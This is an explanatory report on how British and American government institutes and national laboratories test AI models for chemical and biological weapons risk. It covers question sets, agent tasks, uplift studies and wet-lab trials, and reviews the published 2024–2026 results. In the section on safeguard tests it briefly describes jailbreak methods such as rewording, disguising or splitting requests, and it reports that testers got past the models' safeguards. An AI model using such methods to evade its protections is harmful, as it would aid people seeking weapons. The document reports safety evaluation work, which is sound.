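# Government institutes and national laboratories in the chemical and biological testing of AI models

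## Who tests AI models for chemical and biological risk on behalf of governments, and how?

Chemical and biological testing of AI models checks whether a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether the filters around the model would hinder them. Developers run such tests, and since 2023 the British and American governments have run them too, mostly on frontier models (the most capable of their day) and often before release. Officials fear that a model could substitute for a trained adviser by explaining a procedure, finding the mistake in a failed experiment or writing software for a design task. Any of these would reduce the skill an attacker needs.

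### The testing bodies

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) on 2 November 2023, at the close of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had assembled over the previous four months, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. By February 2024 UK AISI had begun testing models before release. Its work on misuse focused on two concerns, chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change, but the announcement, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, included a new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. In July 2026 the institute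 moved to the Cabinet Office under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. NewsTimes' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its staff at roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and including weapons inspectors and public health researchers.

The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its core function had stayed largely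 the same as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* still lists biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks the center should focus on.

CAISI's particular advantage is its access to other agencies. Its 2025 remit was to lead unclassified evaluations and to coordinate with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described agreements with developers that also support testing in classified environments. It also described TRAINS, a taskforce of experts from across government who give feedback on the tests. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, though that count is not limited to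 chemical and biological risk.

The U.S. center has a small budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had estimated about $15 million, because it counted half of a two-year loan, and reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff. Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, which leaves the public record of government testing weighted towards British work.

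The US Department of Energy owns a network of national laboratories, including Los Alamos in New Mexico, some of which design nuclear weapons. When it announced a study with OpenAI, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) pointed to the department's data, supercomputers and workforce, and noted that a White House executive order had given the laboratories a role in evaluating frontier models. The laboratories also have facilities that few software companies have, where people can handle biological material under supervision.

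The official case for government testing rests mainly on access to secret information. The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. An official with access to intelligence may know not only the published literature, as a company's biologist does, but also which steps real weapons programmes have failed at, and can then tell which of a model's answers would matter to an attacker. The paper also argued that testing should be more independent, because most evaluations took place inside the companies, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results.

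Governments need not do all of this work themselves, since a contractor also appears able to write and run a good test. In October 2026 Scale AI, a private company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had made in partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that experts curated the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of different risks and its ability to bring people together. Secret knowledge matters most when testers decide what to ask and how alarming a right answer is.

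### Why the results are hard to read

Most of what an attacker would want to know is dual-use, meaning that it also serves medicine, industry or teaching. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research on DualChem, gave FedScoop the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, since the same process can yield a good material or a bad one. US AISI made the same point about specialised scientific models in a 2024 request for information, covered in FedScoop's *NIST narrows in on risks related to chem-bio AI models*. Such models can speed up the search for drugs, but someone could also use them to design a more virulent pathogen. A correct answer is therefore ambiguous evidence of risk. A model that explains protein synthesis well is useful for teaching chemistry, and testers still have to judge how much the explanation would help someone make something harmful.

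Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy, which is a task with similar steps and a safe product. If a beginner succeeds at the proxy, the testers still have to argue that the real task is no harder in the respects that matter. It may well be harder, since dangerous materials are difficult to obtain and can injure the person handling them. A proxy that leaves out those obstacles makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while giving volunteers too little time makes it look safer than it is.

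Someone with a perfect written protocol can still contaminate every sample, because much of laboratory work depends on practical skill that isn't written down. If that skill is the real barrier, a model that supplies information changes little. But newer models can also interpret images and talk a person through a problem, which might make up for some of the missing experience. One reason Los Alamos gave for its study was that earlier evaluations had covered only written tasks, not vision or voice.

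Testers usually cap the computing effort that a model may spend on a task, and UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changes the capability they measure. Some low scores may therefore reflect the cap. Outsiders can rarely check, since UK AISI withholds the full scope of its methods as too sensitive to publish. Test material may also be withheld for a technical reason. Scale kept the DualChem questions out of circulation so that models would not learn the test.

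### Four kinds of test, from least to most realistic

The simplest test is a question set. Testers give a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, which makes it easy to compare many models. Scale ran DualChem on about 30 frontier models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. The protein question above is typical of the set. These scores don't measure whether a person could use the answers.

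Testers also give models tasks to carry out themselves with software tools. The model acts as an agent that writes code, runs it, reads any errors and tries again. In October 2026 UK AISI published a test of whether coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited information about them. Steph Guerra, a former NIST official, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that these tools produce DNA and RNA sequences, whereas chatbots produce text. Some developers restrict who may use their tools, but the restriction is less effective if an agent can rebuild the tool from the published paper. These tests involve no lab work, and a design that looks good on a computer may fail in the lab. In a notice for a research post, UK AISI listed expert review, published experiments and work with outside wet labs as ways to check the computer results.

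A plan-writing study tests a person working with a model. Testers divide volunteers into two groups, give one the internet and the other the internet plus a model, and ask everyone to write a laboratory protocol. A harmless version might ask for a plan to grow a common teaching-lab bacterium. Experts then judge whether each plan would work. UK AISI has run this kind of research on recreating a virus, comparing non-experts who used a model with people who had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

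The result is a measure of uplift, and uplift figures need care. A simple form is a ratio:

uplift = (share who succeed with the model) ÷ (share who succeed without it)

A fourfold uplift can mean a rise from 2% to 8% or from 20% to 80%, and the practical danger differs greatly between the two. Uplift also depends on the comparison group. FedScoop's report on DualChem described uplift as help beyond what the person already knows. The same model will usually show less uplift when the measure is help beyond what the person could find online.

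The most realistic test is a wet-lab study, in which people do the work with real materials. The Los Alamos design consisted of a safe protocol of standard laboratory tasks and a comparison of how many tasks people completed, and how accurately, with a model's help. Only this kind of study tests manual skill directly, but it is slow and needs a laboratory, volunteers and supervisors, so testers cannot repeat it for every new model.

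Question-based tests are therefore most useful for ruling out danger. A model that does badly on them, even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, probably will not help anyone much with laboratory work. Testers need to observe people attempting that work with a higher-scoring model to find out whether it helps.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

All four are capability tests, which measure what a model can do or help a person do. Safeguards distort the results, because a model that refuses a question scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. Developers therefore often give testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST said of CAISI's evaluations. A model without its refusal training is usually called a helpful-only model.

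In a safeguard test, the testers leave the model's protections on and try to get around them. They may reword a request, disguise it or split it into parts that look harmless. They mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful requests. They may target the model's own training to refuse, or a classifier, a separate model that reads the conversation and blocks dangerous content. UK AISI's founding paper included plans for attacking whole systems and for examining single components more closely.

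A capability test estimates how dangerous a model is, and someone must then decide how much danger is too much, whereas a successful jailbreak exposes a specific fault that the developer can try to repair. NewsTimes reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. That finding concerns the strength of the models' protections and does not show how much a novice could achieve after getting past them.

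Scale used DualChem to study both how much models help and whether they withhold help. The models answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use, and how readily they answered did not track the balance of risk and benefit.

### What counts as producing a safeguard

A government test can be excellent and protect nobody, if nothing changes afterwards. A government body that deals with a developer may do any of the following:

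- (a) report a result and leave the decision to the developer;
- (b) find a fault that the developer then repairs;
- (c) build a safeguard, alone or jointly;
- (d) require a safeguard.

One project can involve more than one of these. In each case it helps to ask who decided, who built the protection, and what would probably have happened without the government body.

The institutes' stated role was at first close to (a). The UK government wrote in 2023 that UK AISI was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. In 2025 UK AISI described its work as going beyond risk assessment to carrying out and funding research that improves safety measures, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists developing mitigations as part of the institute's job. This points towards (c), although research into whether a safeguard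 would work only becomes a safeguard when it is put between a user and a model. As for (d), Transformer noted in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that UK AISI had no direct regulatory powers either. Another part of government could still impose a requirement based on an institute's findings, in which case the institute would have informed the decision without making it.

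The hardest question is what would have happened without the body, because developers also test their own models and hire other outsiders to test them. A repair is stronger evidence of the body's effect if the company's own staff had missed the fault than if they were already fixing it. Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests at release. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found less or reported in private, and developers choose what to include in their system cards.

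## What did the joint US and UK tests of 2024 measure, and what did they find?

At the end of 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Sonnet report was the first in which they shared results from parallel tests of one model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Both models are now long out of date. Later systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The reports are still useful for their method, because the institutes described the biology test in enough detail for an outsider to follow each step.

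### The British test of June 2024

UK AISI had already tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Anthropic gave the institute a near-final version before launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. UK AISI then shared its results with US AISI under a memorandum of understanding, which followed from a partnership the two countries had announced that April.

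Hersey (2024) reported in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* that Sonnet was understood to be only the second model any developer had submitted to UK AISI since the institute's creation. UK AISI told Hersey that it would publish part of its results at some point. Anthropic's addendum included none of them. It described the company's own tests of the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects and of how much the model improved non-experts' performance. The model stayed below the "thresholds of concern" that Anthropic had set in advance, and the company kept it at level 2 of its AI Safety Levels (ASL), a scale on which higher levels require stricter safeguards.

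In its launch post, Anthropic presented the British test as part of an effort to have outside experts test and refine the model's safety mechanisms. The only refinement it described was an update to its classifiers after feedback from child-safety specialists at Thorn, a non-profit organisation. UK AISI may have prompted other changes, but the public record of June 2024 contains no sign of any.

How much UK AISI could learn depended on the version of the model it received. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that the institute had only the shallowest kind of access, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The post also cited the addendum, which described the techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal to the company. This inference from silence is weak evidence, but if it is right, refusals may have hidden some of the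 model's ability from the British testers, while Anthropic's own staff could correct for them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

### From one tester to two

US AISI joined as a tester in the autumn. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December. A longer technical report accompanied each summary. Although the public could read the findings only after each model's release, the institutes gave their initial findings to the developer before launch, so the developer had a chance to act on them.

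The institutes ran separate tests and discussed methods and interpretation with each other. The Sonnet exercise covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards, and the o1 exercise covered all of these except safeguards. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped US AISI with o1's biology tests, an early case of the institute drawing on other agencies.

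Before each full run, staff tested the model on a small development set and read the records, looking for anything in the set-up that held the model back. They then adjusted their prompts and software. With o1 they had to do this twice, because the early version OpenAI supplied often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its output. Staff built in ways for it to recover from errors and ran the full set again.

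### How the biology test worked

US AISI used LAB-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. Its public version had 1,967 questions in eight categories. Leading models already did about as well as experts on tests of textbook knowledge, so US AISI would have learned little from a slightly higher score on another such test. LAB-Bench questions can require combining several sources or using specialist software. The benchmark's creators had also recorded PhD-level biologists' scores, which gave US AISI a human baseline.

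US AISI and UK AISI's Sonnet report describes the five categories US AISI used, which contain 1,166 questions in total. The last column of the table is calculated from the number of questions, as explained below.

| Question set | Questions | What it tests | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | 2 points |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Multi-step plans for joining and copying pieces of DNA | 9 points |
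| ProtocolQA | 108 | Understanding and troubleshooting laboratory protocols | 5 points |
| FigQA | 181 | Interpreting figures in biology papers | 4 points |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpreting tables in biology papers | 3 points |

US AISI thought the first three might be particularly relevant to biological risk, because they test core laboratory work. The last two test whether a model can read a scientific paper, a skill that matters to almost any biologist.

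The biologists who set the baseline could use outside tools on the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI gave the models similar tools for those two sets: a Python interpreter and free packages for handling sequences and simulating cloning. The model worked as an agent, running code in an isolated environment until it submitted an answer. US AISI did not offer these tools for the other three sets because it did not expect them to help.

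**Forced answers.** LAB-Bench can include an option to abstain by choosing "Insufficient Information". US AISI took that option away from the models, so they had to choose an answer every time. The biologists had been allowed to abstain, however, and counting each of their abstentions as a wrong answer would have been unfair to them. US AISI instead credited every abstention with the chance of a lucky guess:

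score = (right answers + abstentions × chance of a lucky guess) ÷ all questions

For example, an expert might answer 80 of 100 four-option questions, get 65 right and abstain on the other 20. The abstentions earn 20 × ¼ = 5 points, so the expert scores (65 + 5) ÷ 100, or 70%. Without that credit the score would be 65%, and counting only the questions answered it would be 81%. The rule probably understates experts' knowledge a little, since a biologist who is unsure can often rule out one or two options and would do better than chance if required to guess.

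US AISI also repeated the benchmark's original set-up, in which models could abstain and had no tools. The models attempted fewer questions than the biologists but still got a larger share of their attempts wrong. This comparison favours the biologists, who often needed tools to reach their scores.

**Uncertainty.** Each score in the reports comes with an error bar of one standard error. This is an estimate of how far the score would typically move if LAB-Bench had contained a different sample of similar questions. For questions marked right or wrong it is approximately:

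standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 33), or about 9 percentage points, on the 33 cloning questions and about 2 points on the 600 sequence questions. A score of 50% on the cloning set is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true ability between 33% and 67%. Each cloning question is also worth 3 points, so a modest difference between two models on that set is weak evidence that one is more capable.

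The error bars also do not reflect how much the results might have changed if the testers had built the software around the model differently, as US AISI and UK AISI (2024) noted in the o1 report.

### What US AISI found

The reports show the scores in bar charts and describe them in words, but don't give exact percentages. The comparisons with the human baseline below use the scores achieved with tools for the first two sets.

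| Question set | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | Slightly better than experts | Weaker than experts, but approaching them |
| CloningScenarios | Significantly weaker | Weaker on single attempts, about equal on a vote of 20 |
| ProtocolQA | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| FigQA | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| TableQA | Similar | Similar |

Both models matched experts at reading tables, a skill US AISI had not singled out as relevant to risk. Both did worse than experts on laboratory protocols, which have a clearer link to risk.

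US AISI also compared each model with others already available. The upgraded Sonnet performed about as well overall as its predecessor and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, although with tools it beat all three on SeqQA. For o1, US AISI added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison and found that o1 roughly matched the best of them. So neither launch appears to have given the public much biological ability that other models didn't already offer.

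These comparisons between models are rough. The testers had tuned their software mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, partly to avoid missing a real jump in the new model's ability, and that tuning could explain some of Sonnet's lead on SeqQA. The faults in the early version of o1 could also explain some of it. The institutes wrote that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests.

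#### The effect of tools

Tools made a large difference on SeqQA, the set of sequence questions. Sonnet scored significantly below the experts without tools and slightly above them with tools. Every model in the o1 exercise also improved on SeqQA when it had tools. On the cloning questions, tools had no clear effect for Sonnet and a marginal effect for o1.

This is probably because many sequence questions can be answered by calculation. Software can count the letters in a stretch of DNA, or find where an enzyme would cut it, without error, so the model only needs to choose the right operation and write a few lines of code. Planning a cloning procedure requires more judgement about which steps to take, which the packages do not supply.

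A test without tools can therefore badly underrate a model. US AISI argued that the results with tools were more realistic, since real users often have similar software. Part of the improvement came from the software, which a trained biologist could use without any model. A beginner who cannot program would get more from the combination, but LAB-Bench does not include beginners, so it could not measure how much more.

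#### Asking the same question twenty times

US AISI also had o1 answer each cloning question 20 times and scored only its most frequent answer. On this measure, o1 with tools matched the human baseline.

Voting helps when a model's mistakes are scattered, but not when it keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a model picks the right option half of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over three wrong options. It will score about 50% on single attempts but much higher by a vote over 20 attempts, because the right option will usually win.

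A patient user can do the same thing at home, which makes the higher score relevant to misuse. The reported result can also depend on how much testers choose to spend. US AISI did not try voting on SeqQA because of the cost. Making 20 attempts at each of the 33 cloning questions takes 660 runs, while doing the same for the 600 SeqQA questions would take 12,000. The cloning result is uncertain, however, because it is based on only 33 questions.

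#### Taking the options away

A model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by eliminating the wrong ones. To see how much this mattered, US AISI removed the options from five types of SeqQA question, with 40 questions of each type. It chose types with a single unambiguous answer, such as the length of a piece of DNA, so that a computer could still mark the responses.

o1 and most of the other models generally did worse without the options. The exception was a type of question that asks how many fragments result when enzymes cut a sequence. There o1 and several other models did about equally well in both formats. US AISI suggested that the options gave little help in that case, because a model either finds the cutting sites or does not.

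Lost opportunities to guess explain only part of the drop. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one. For example, it gave a length of 380 where the answer key had 379, and fragments of 50, 876 and 74 where the key had 49, 876 and 75. On a multiple-choice question, a model that calculated 380 could have picked 379 as the nearest option. Someone checking the size of a DNA fragment in an ordinary laboratory would hardly notice a difference of one in 380, so the free-response scores may understate the models' practical usefulness, although the multiple-choice scores probably overstate their understanding.

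### What the reports could not show

The test's biggest gap is that US AISI examined practical research tasks and did not ask about biological weapons. US AISI and UK AISI's Sonnet report states that the test left out the model's knowledge of weapons and its ability to help with plainly dangerous activities. A model that scores poorly on LAB-Bench could therefore still know a particular dangerous fact.

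The institutes did not list chemistry among the areas for either exercise, even though UK AISI had run chemical and biological tests on publicly available models in April 2024. Neither report can therefore support any claim about chemical weapons.

UK AISI tested both models in biology but withheld its findings both times. The reports say only that it was not publishing them "at this time", though UK AISI has explained that in general it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. The only published biology results are therefore from US AISI, which used public questions about ordinary research. US AISI could probably publish them because the questions were so ordinary, in which case its results may reveal less about weapons than the British ones. Readers cannot tell whether the British findings were more or less worrying.

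Another drawback of public questions is that a model may have been trained on them. The institutes gave this as a reason for including private tasks in UK AISI's cyber tests, but US AISI's biology test had no private questions.

The tests could also have understated the models' abilities. The institutes had limited time and spent much less on each task than a human expert's work would have cost. They expected real users to find better ways of getting results from the models. According to the o1 report, US AISI remained uncertain how o1's biological capabilities might translate into real-world risks, because it lacked better question sets and had no laboratory data. Both reports recommend wet-lab studies.

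In each report, the institutes caution readers not to take the results as showing whether a system is safe or appropriate for release.

The developers still decided what safeguards their models needed. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* (October 2024) mentions the joint test but gives no results from it. Anthropic relied on its own tests, in which the upgraded Sonnet had improved in both knowledge and skills in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear area, and judged that the model did not yet need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The launch announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), mentions both the joint test and the decision to stay at ASL-2 but does not connect them. Neither document attributes any change in the model to the institutes. OpenAI gave its own assessment of o1 in that model's system card.

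In the biology work on Sonnet, government testers therefore seem to have supplied information and left the choice to Anthropic. The findings may have influenced the company in private, but a result of "mostly below experts, about level with existing models" gave it little reason to change course and was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusions.

### Was the Sonnet result alarming?

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted more federal oversight of AI, called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination". It pointed to the finding that the model, with software tools, could match and sometimes exceed experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, which the group said could help someone engineer a harmful biological agent. Both institutes had also found that they could get past the safeguards in most cases on the version of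 Sonnet they tested. The group argued that if human biologists offered terrorists free help with designing a virus, the country would face a national security crisis.

The comparison with human biologists goes well beyond the evidence. Sonnet outscored the experts on one of five question sets, by a small margin and only with tools. In that set, it had to pick the right answer about a sequence from a list, which falls far short of designing a virus. Sonnet was significantly weaker than the experts on cloning plans and laboratory protocols, both of which a person would need to turn a design into a living organism. A human biologist who offered to help would bring all of these skills, along with practical experience that no question set measures.

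The Center for AI Policy's argument about the safeguards was stronger. A weak safeguard matters even while a model's abilities are modest, because the next model may be more capable and have the same weakness. The institutes cautioned that a developer may have other protections outside the model, and that their safeguard results could not establish how risky the model was. The Center was also right that the short testing period made users likely to find further ways past the safeguards. The missing weapons test is another reason for caution, since the published biology results do not prove that Sonnet was harmless.

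The institutes set no pass mark, so Sonnet could not fail their tests. They compared it with experts and with other models, but did not say how good at biology a model would have to be before anyone should hold it back. The Center for AI Policy nonetheless argued that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall and its successors would face delays. It asked Congress, at a minimum, to formally authorise US AISI and empower it to continue its research and support the development of safety standards.

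## What else have UK AISI and CAISI found about chemical and biological capability?

UK AISI left its biology findings out of both joint reports but has published others, mostly in a short update in May 2024 and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The update found that models did about as well as experts on written science questions, and the later report found that they helped non-experts write workable laboratory plans. CAISI has published far less. Its public results are scores on general science questions and one test of how readily a Chinese model answers sensitive questions about biology.

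### The question test of May 2024

UK AISI ran the test in April 2024 on models that the public could already use, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It tested five models and referred to them by colour instead of name. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models these were, or whether the institute had the latest versions.

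The models answered more than 600 questions in four areas: basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and the automation of biology with laboratory robots. Experts wrote the questions for the institute's private use, so the models had probably not seen them in training. Someone with a textbook could answer the basic questions, but the advanced ones required particular papers or laboratory experience. Some questions were phrased as a beginner might ask them and contained a misconception that the model had to notice. Others were phrased in a specialist's jargon. The models had to answer in their own words, whereas LAB-Bench was multiple choice.

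For comparison, people with PhDs or relevant work experience answered the same kinds of question, with web access and up to an hour for each. Only two experts answered each basic biology question, only three answered each question on chemistry and automation, and eleven divided the advanced biology set among themselves.

Most of the models did about as well as these experts. The Green model was slightly weaker, and the Yellow model gave incomplete answers more often than the experts did. The Purple model beat the experts at suggesting experimental approaches in advanced biology. Models made mistakes an expert would be unlikely to make, such as inventing function names when writing code for laboratory robots.

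Another AI model marked the answers, and UK AISI compared its marks with those of human experts. The automated marker accepted an answer that humans had judged wrong less than 1% of the time. It was less reliable on partly correct answers. UK AISI measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

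Human markers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the automated marker agreed with the humans at only 0.52. The finding that models rarely got credit for wrong answers is therefore reliable, but the Yellow model's shortfall is less certain because it depended on partial answers.

UK AISI gave each developer detailed findings on its own model so that the developer could assess and improve the model's safety. The institute did not report what the developers did with the findings.

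### What the Trends Report measured

By December 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 systems over two years. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results on models released between 2022 and October 2025, again without naming the models. Its main biology results follow.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Experts, who scored 38% | Best models scored up to 60% higher |
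| Troubleshooting questions in biology | Experts, who scored 44% | Best models scored almost 90% higher |
| Troubleshooting from images | Experts, who scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Models first beat experts in mid-2025 |
| Protocols written by a model | A pass mark of 5 out of 10 | Models first passed in late 2024 |
| Protocols written by non-experts | Non-experts with only the internet | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
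| Novices in a wet lab | None given | Novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model |

The percentages in the first two rows are relative to the experts' scores. On the biology questions, "60% higher" than the experts' 38% is about 61%, so the best models still lost roughly four marks in ten. On troubleshooting, "almost 90% higher" than the experts' 44% is about 83%.

The biology set contained more than 280 questions, so the standard error of a model's score is at most about 3 percentage points, and the choice of questions cannot explain a lead of 23 points. The human baseline is a more likely source of error. UK AISI drew it from PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Policy specialists may know less about laboratory technique than working biologists, and a baseline that included many of them would be too low, but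 UK AISI did not publish how many it included.

### Writing a laboratory plan

UK AISI asked models to write full instructions for dual-use biology procedures. Two AI models scored each protocol from 1 to 10, with a score below 5 meaning that it lacked at least one essential component. The institute then had some of the protocols tested in a wet lab to check whether the scores matched real feasibility. It reported that the tested protocols were feasible, but not how many were tested or how it selected them. If it tested only high-scoring protocols, the check shows that a high score can be right, but not how often a low-scoring protocol would also have worked.

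A model working alone produced these protocols, but for misuse it matters more how much a model helps a person with no scientific background. UK AISI therefore compared non-experts who used frontier models with a group who had only the internet, asking both to write a protocol for viral recovery (producing a virus in the laboratory). The group with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

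Odds are easy to mistake for probability. They are calculated as:

odds = share who succeed ÷ share who fail

So 4.7 times the odds does not mean people were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. The increase in their chance of success depends on the success rate with the internet alone, which UK AISI did not publish. The table below shows the increase for four possible internet-only success rates.

| Success with the internet alone | Success with a model | Range implied by the interval | Increase in the success rate |
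|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 5% to 14% | 4.4-fold |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% | 3.4-fold |
| 30% | 67% | 55% to 77% | 2.2-fold |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% | 1.6-fold |

In the top row most people fail even with a model's help, and in the bottom row most people succeed.

UK AISI also left out the size of the groups. If the interval is the usual 95% interval and each protocol counts as an independent result, the study would have needed at least about 260 protocols to reach this precision. That would make it a fairly large study, and even the low end of the interval is a substantial effect, so the finding that models help non-experts write better plans is credible.

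### Help at the bench

People who follow a protocol run into problems that the protocol does not mention. UK AISI tested whether models could help with these by asking the models open-ended questions about common faults in experiments. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested could do so. AI models marked these answers too, and the institute wrote that it was still working on how to validate automated marking.

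A beginner may not be able to describe a fault in words, so UK AISI also wrote questions around images, covering problems such as contamination, identifying colonies in a dish, and reading test equipment. Until mid-2025, models' answers were far worse than the advice a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could give. Models then overtook these experts. However, the test supplied a relevant image with each question, whereas a beginner in a real laboratory would first have to notice that something was wrong and photograph the right thing.

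UK AISI's wet-lab work should be the best evidence of whether such advice helps in practice, but it is also the least documented. The institute reported that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard tasks when they had a model, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It did not give the number of participants, the success rate or a description of the tasks. It also did not mention a comparison group without a model, so readers cannot tell how many of the novices would have succeeded anyway. Those who used the model more may have succeeded more often because its advice helped, or because more motivated people both asked more questions and worked more carefully.

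A published trial by another group, Active Site, gives reason for caution. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of molecular biology tasks. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading models from mid-2025. The models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks, the trial's main measure, although the results leaned in their favour.

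Both findings can be true. UK AISI claimed that novices with a model can succeed, while Active Site measured whether they succeed more often than novices without one. UK AISI may also have set shorter tasks or given people more support. For now Active Site's result deserves more weight, because readers can see how the group obtained it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the paper on the Los Alamos study, notes that there had been "few public, systematic attempts" at this kind of measurement.

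### Design work on a computer

UK AISI also tested models as agents on designing plasmids, circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. This design step comes before laboratory work and requires finding the right DNA sequences in databases and joining them in the right order.

In an easy version, the agent received the database keys for the sequences it needed, while in a hard version it had to work out which sequences to look for. By 2025 agents could find sequences from general instructions, but they struggled to finish a design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

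As Transformer reported, UK AISI suggested that work on a plasmid "might now be streamlined from weeks to days". The models could not reliably complete a design, so users would probably need to be able to spot and correct the errors to save that much time. A trained biologist would therefore benefit sooner than a beginner.

### Results on the models of 2026

UK AISI wrote in 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, but by mid-November 2026 its blog listed no second edition. It had published evaluations of named 2026 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but these covered cyberattacks. There is no public update to the protocol, troubleshooting or novice results.

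On 26 October 2026 the institute published two posts on biology. One is about a safeguard that removes viral proteins from the training data of specialised biological models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that this filtering is selective but easy to undo. The other post reports a capability test on recent general-purpose models.

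*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of UK AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) explains the reason for the test. Biosecurity specialists used to treat chatbots and biological AI tools as separate dangers, because chatbots help novices and biological AI tools help experts do more. A coding agent that can build or modify these tools connects the two dangers.

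Muthupandiyan and colleagues gave each agent the original training data, 12 hours and one graphics processor, with no internet access. The agent received either the abstract of the paper that described the tool or the whole paper, and made three attempts under each condition. The researchers then compared the rebuilt tool with the original:

fidelity = rebuilt tool's score ÷ original tool's score × 100%

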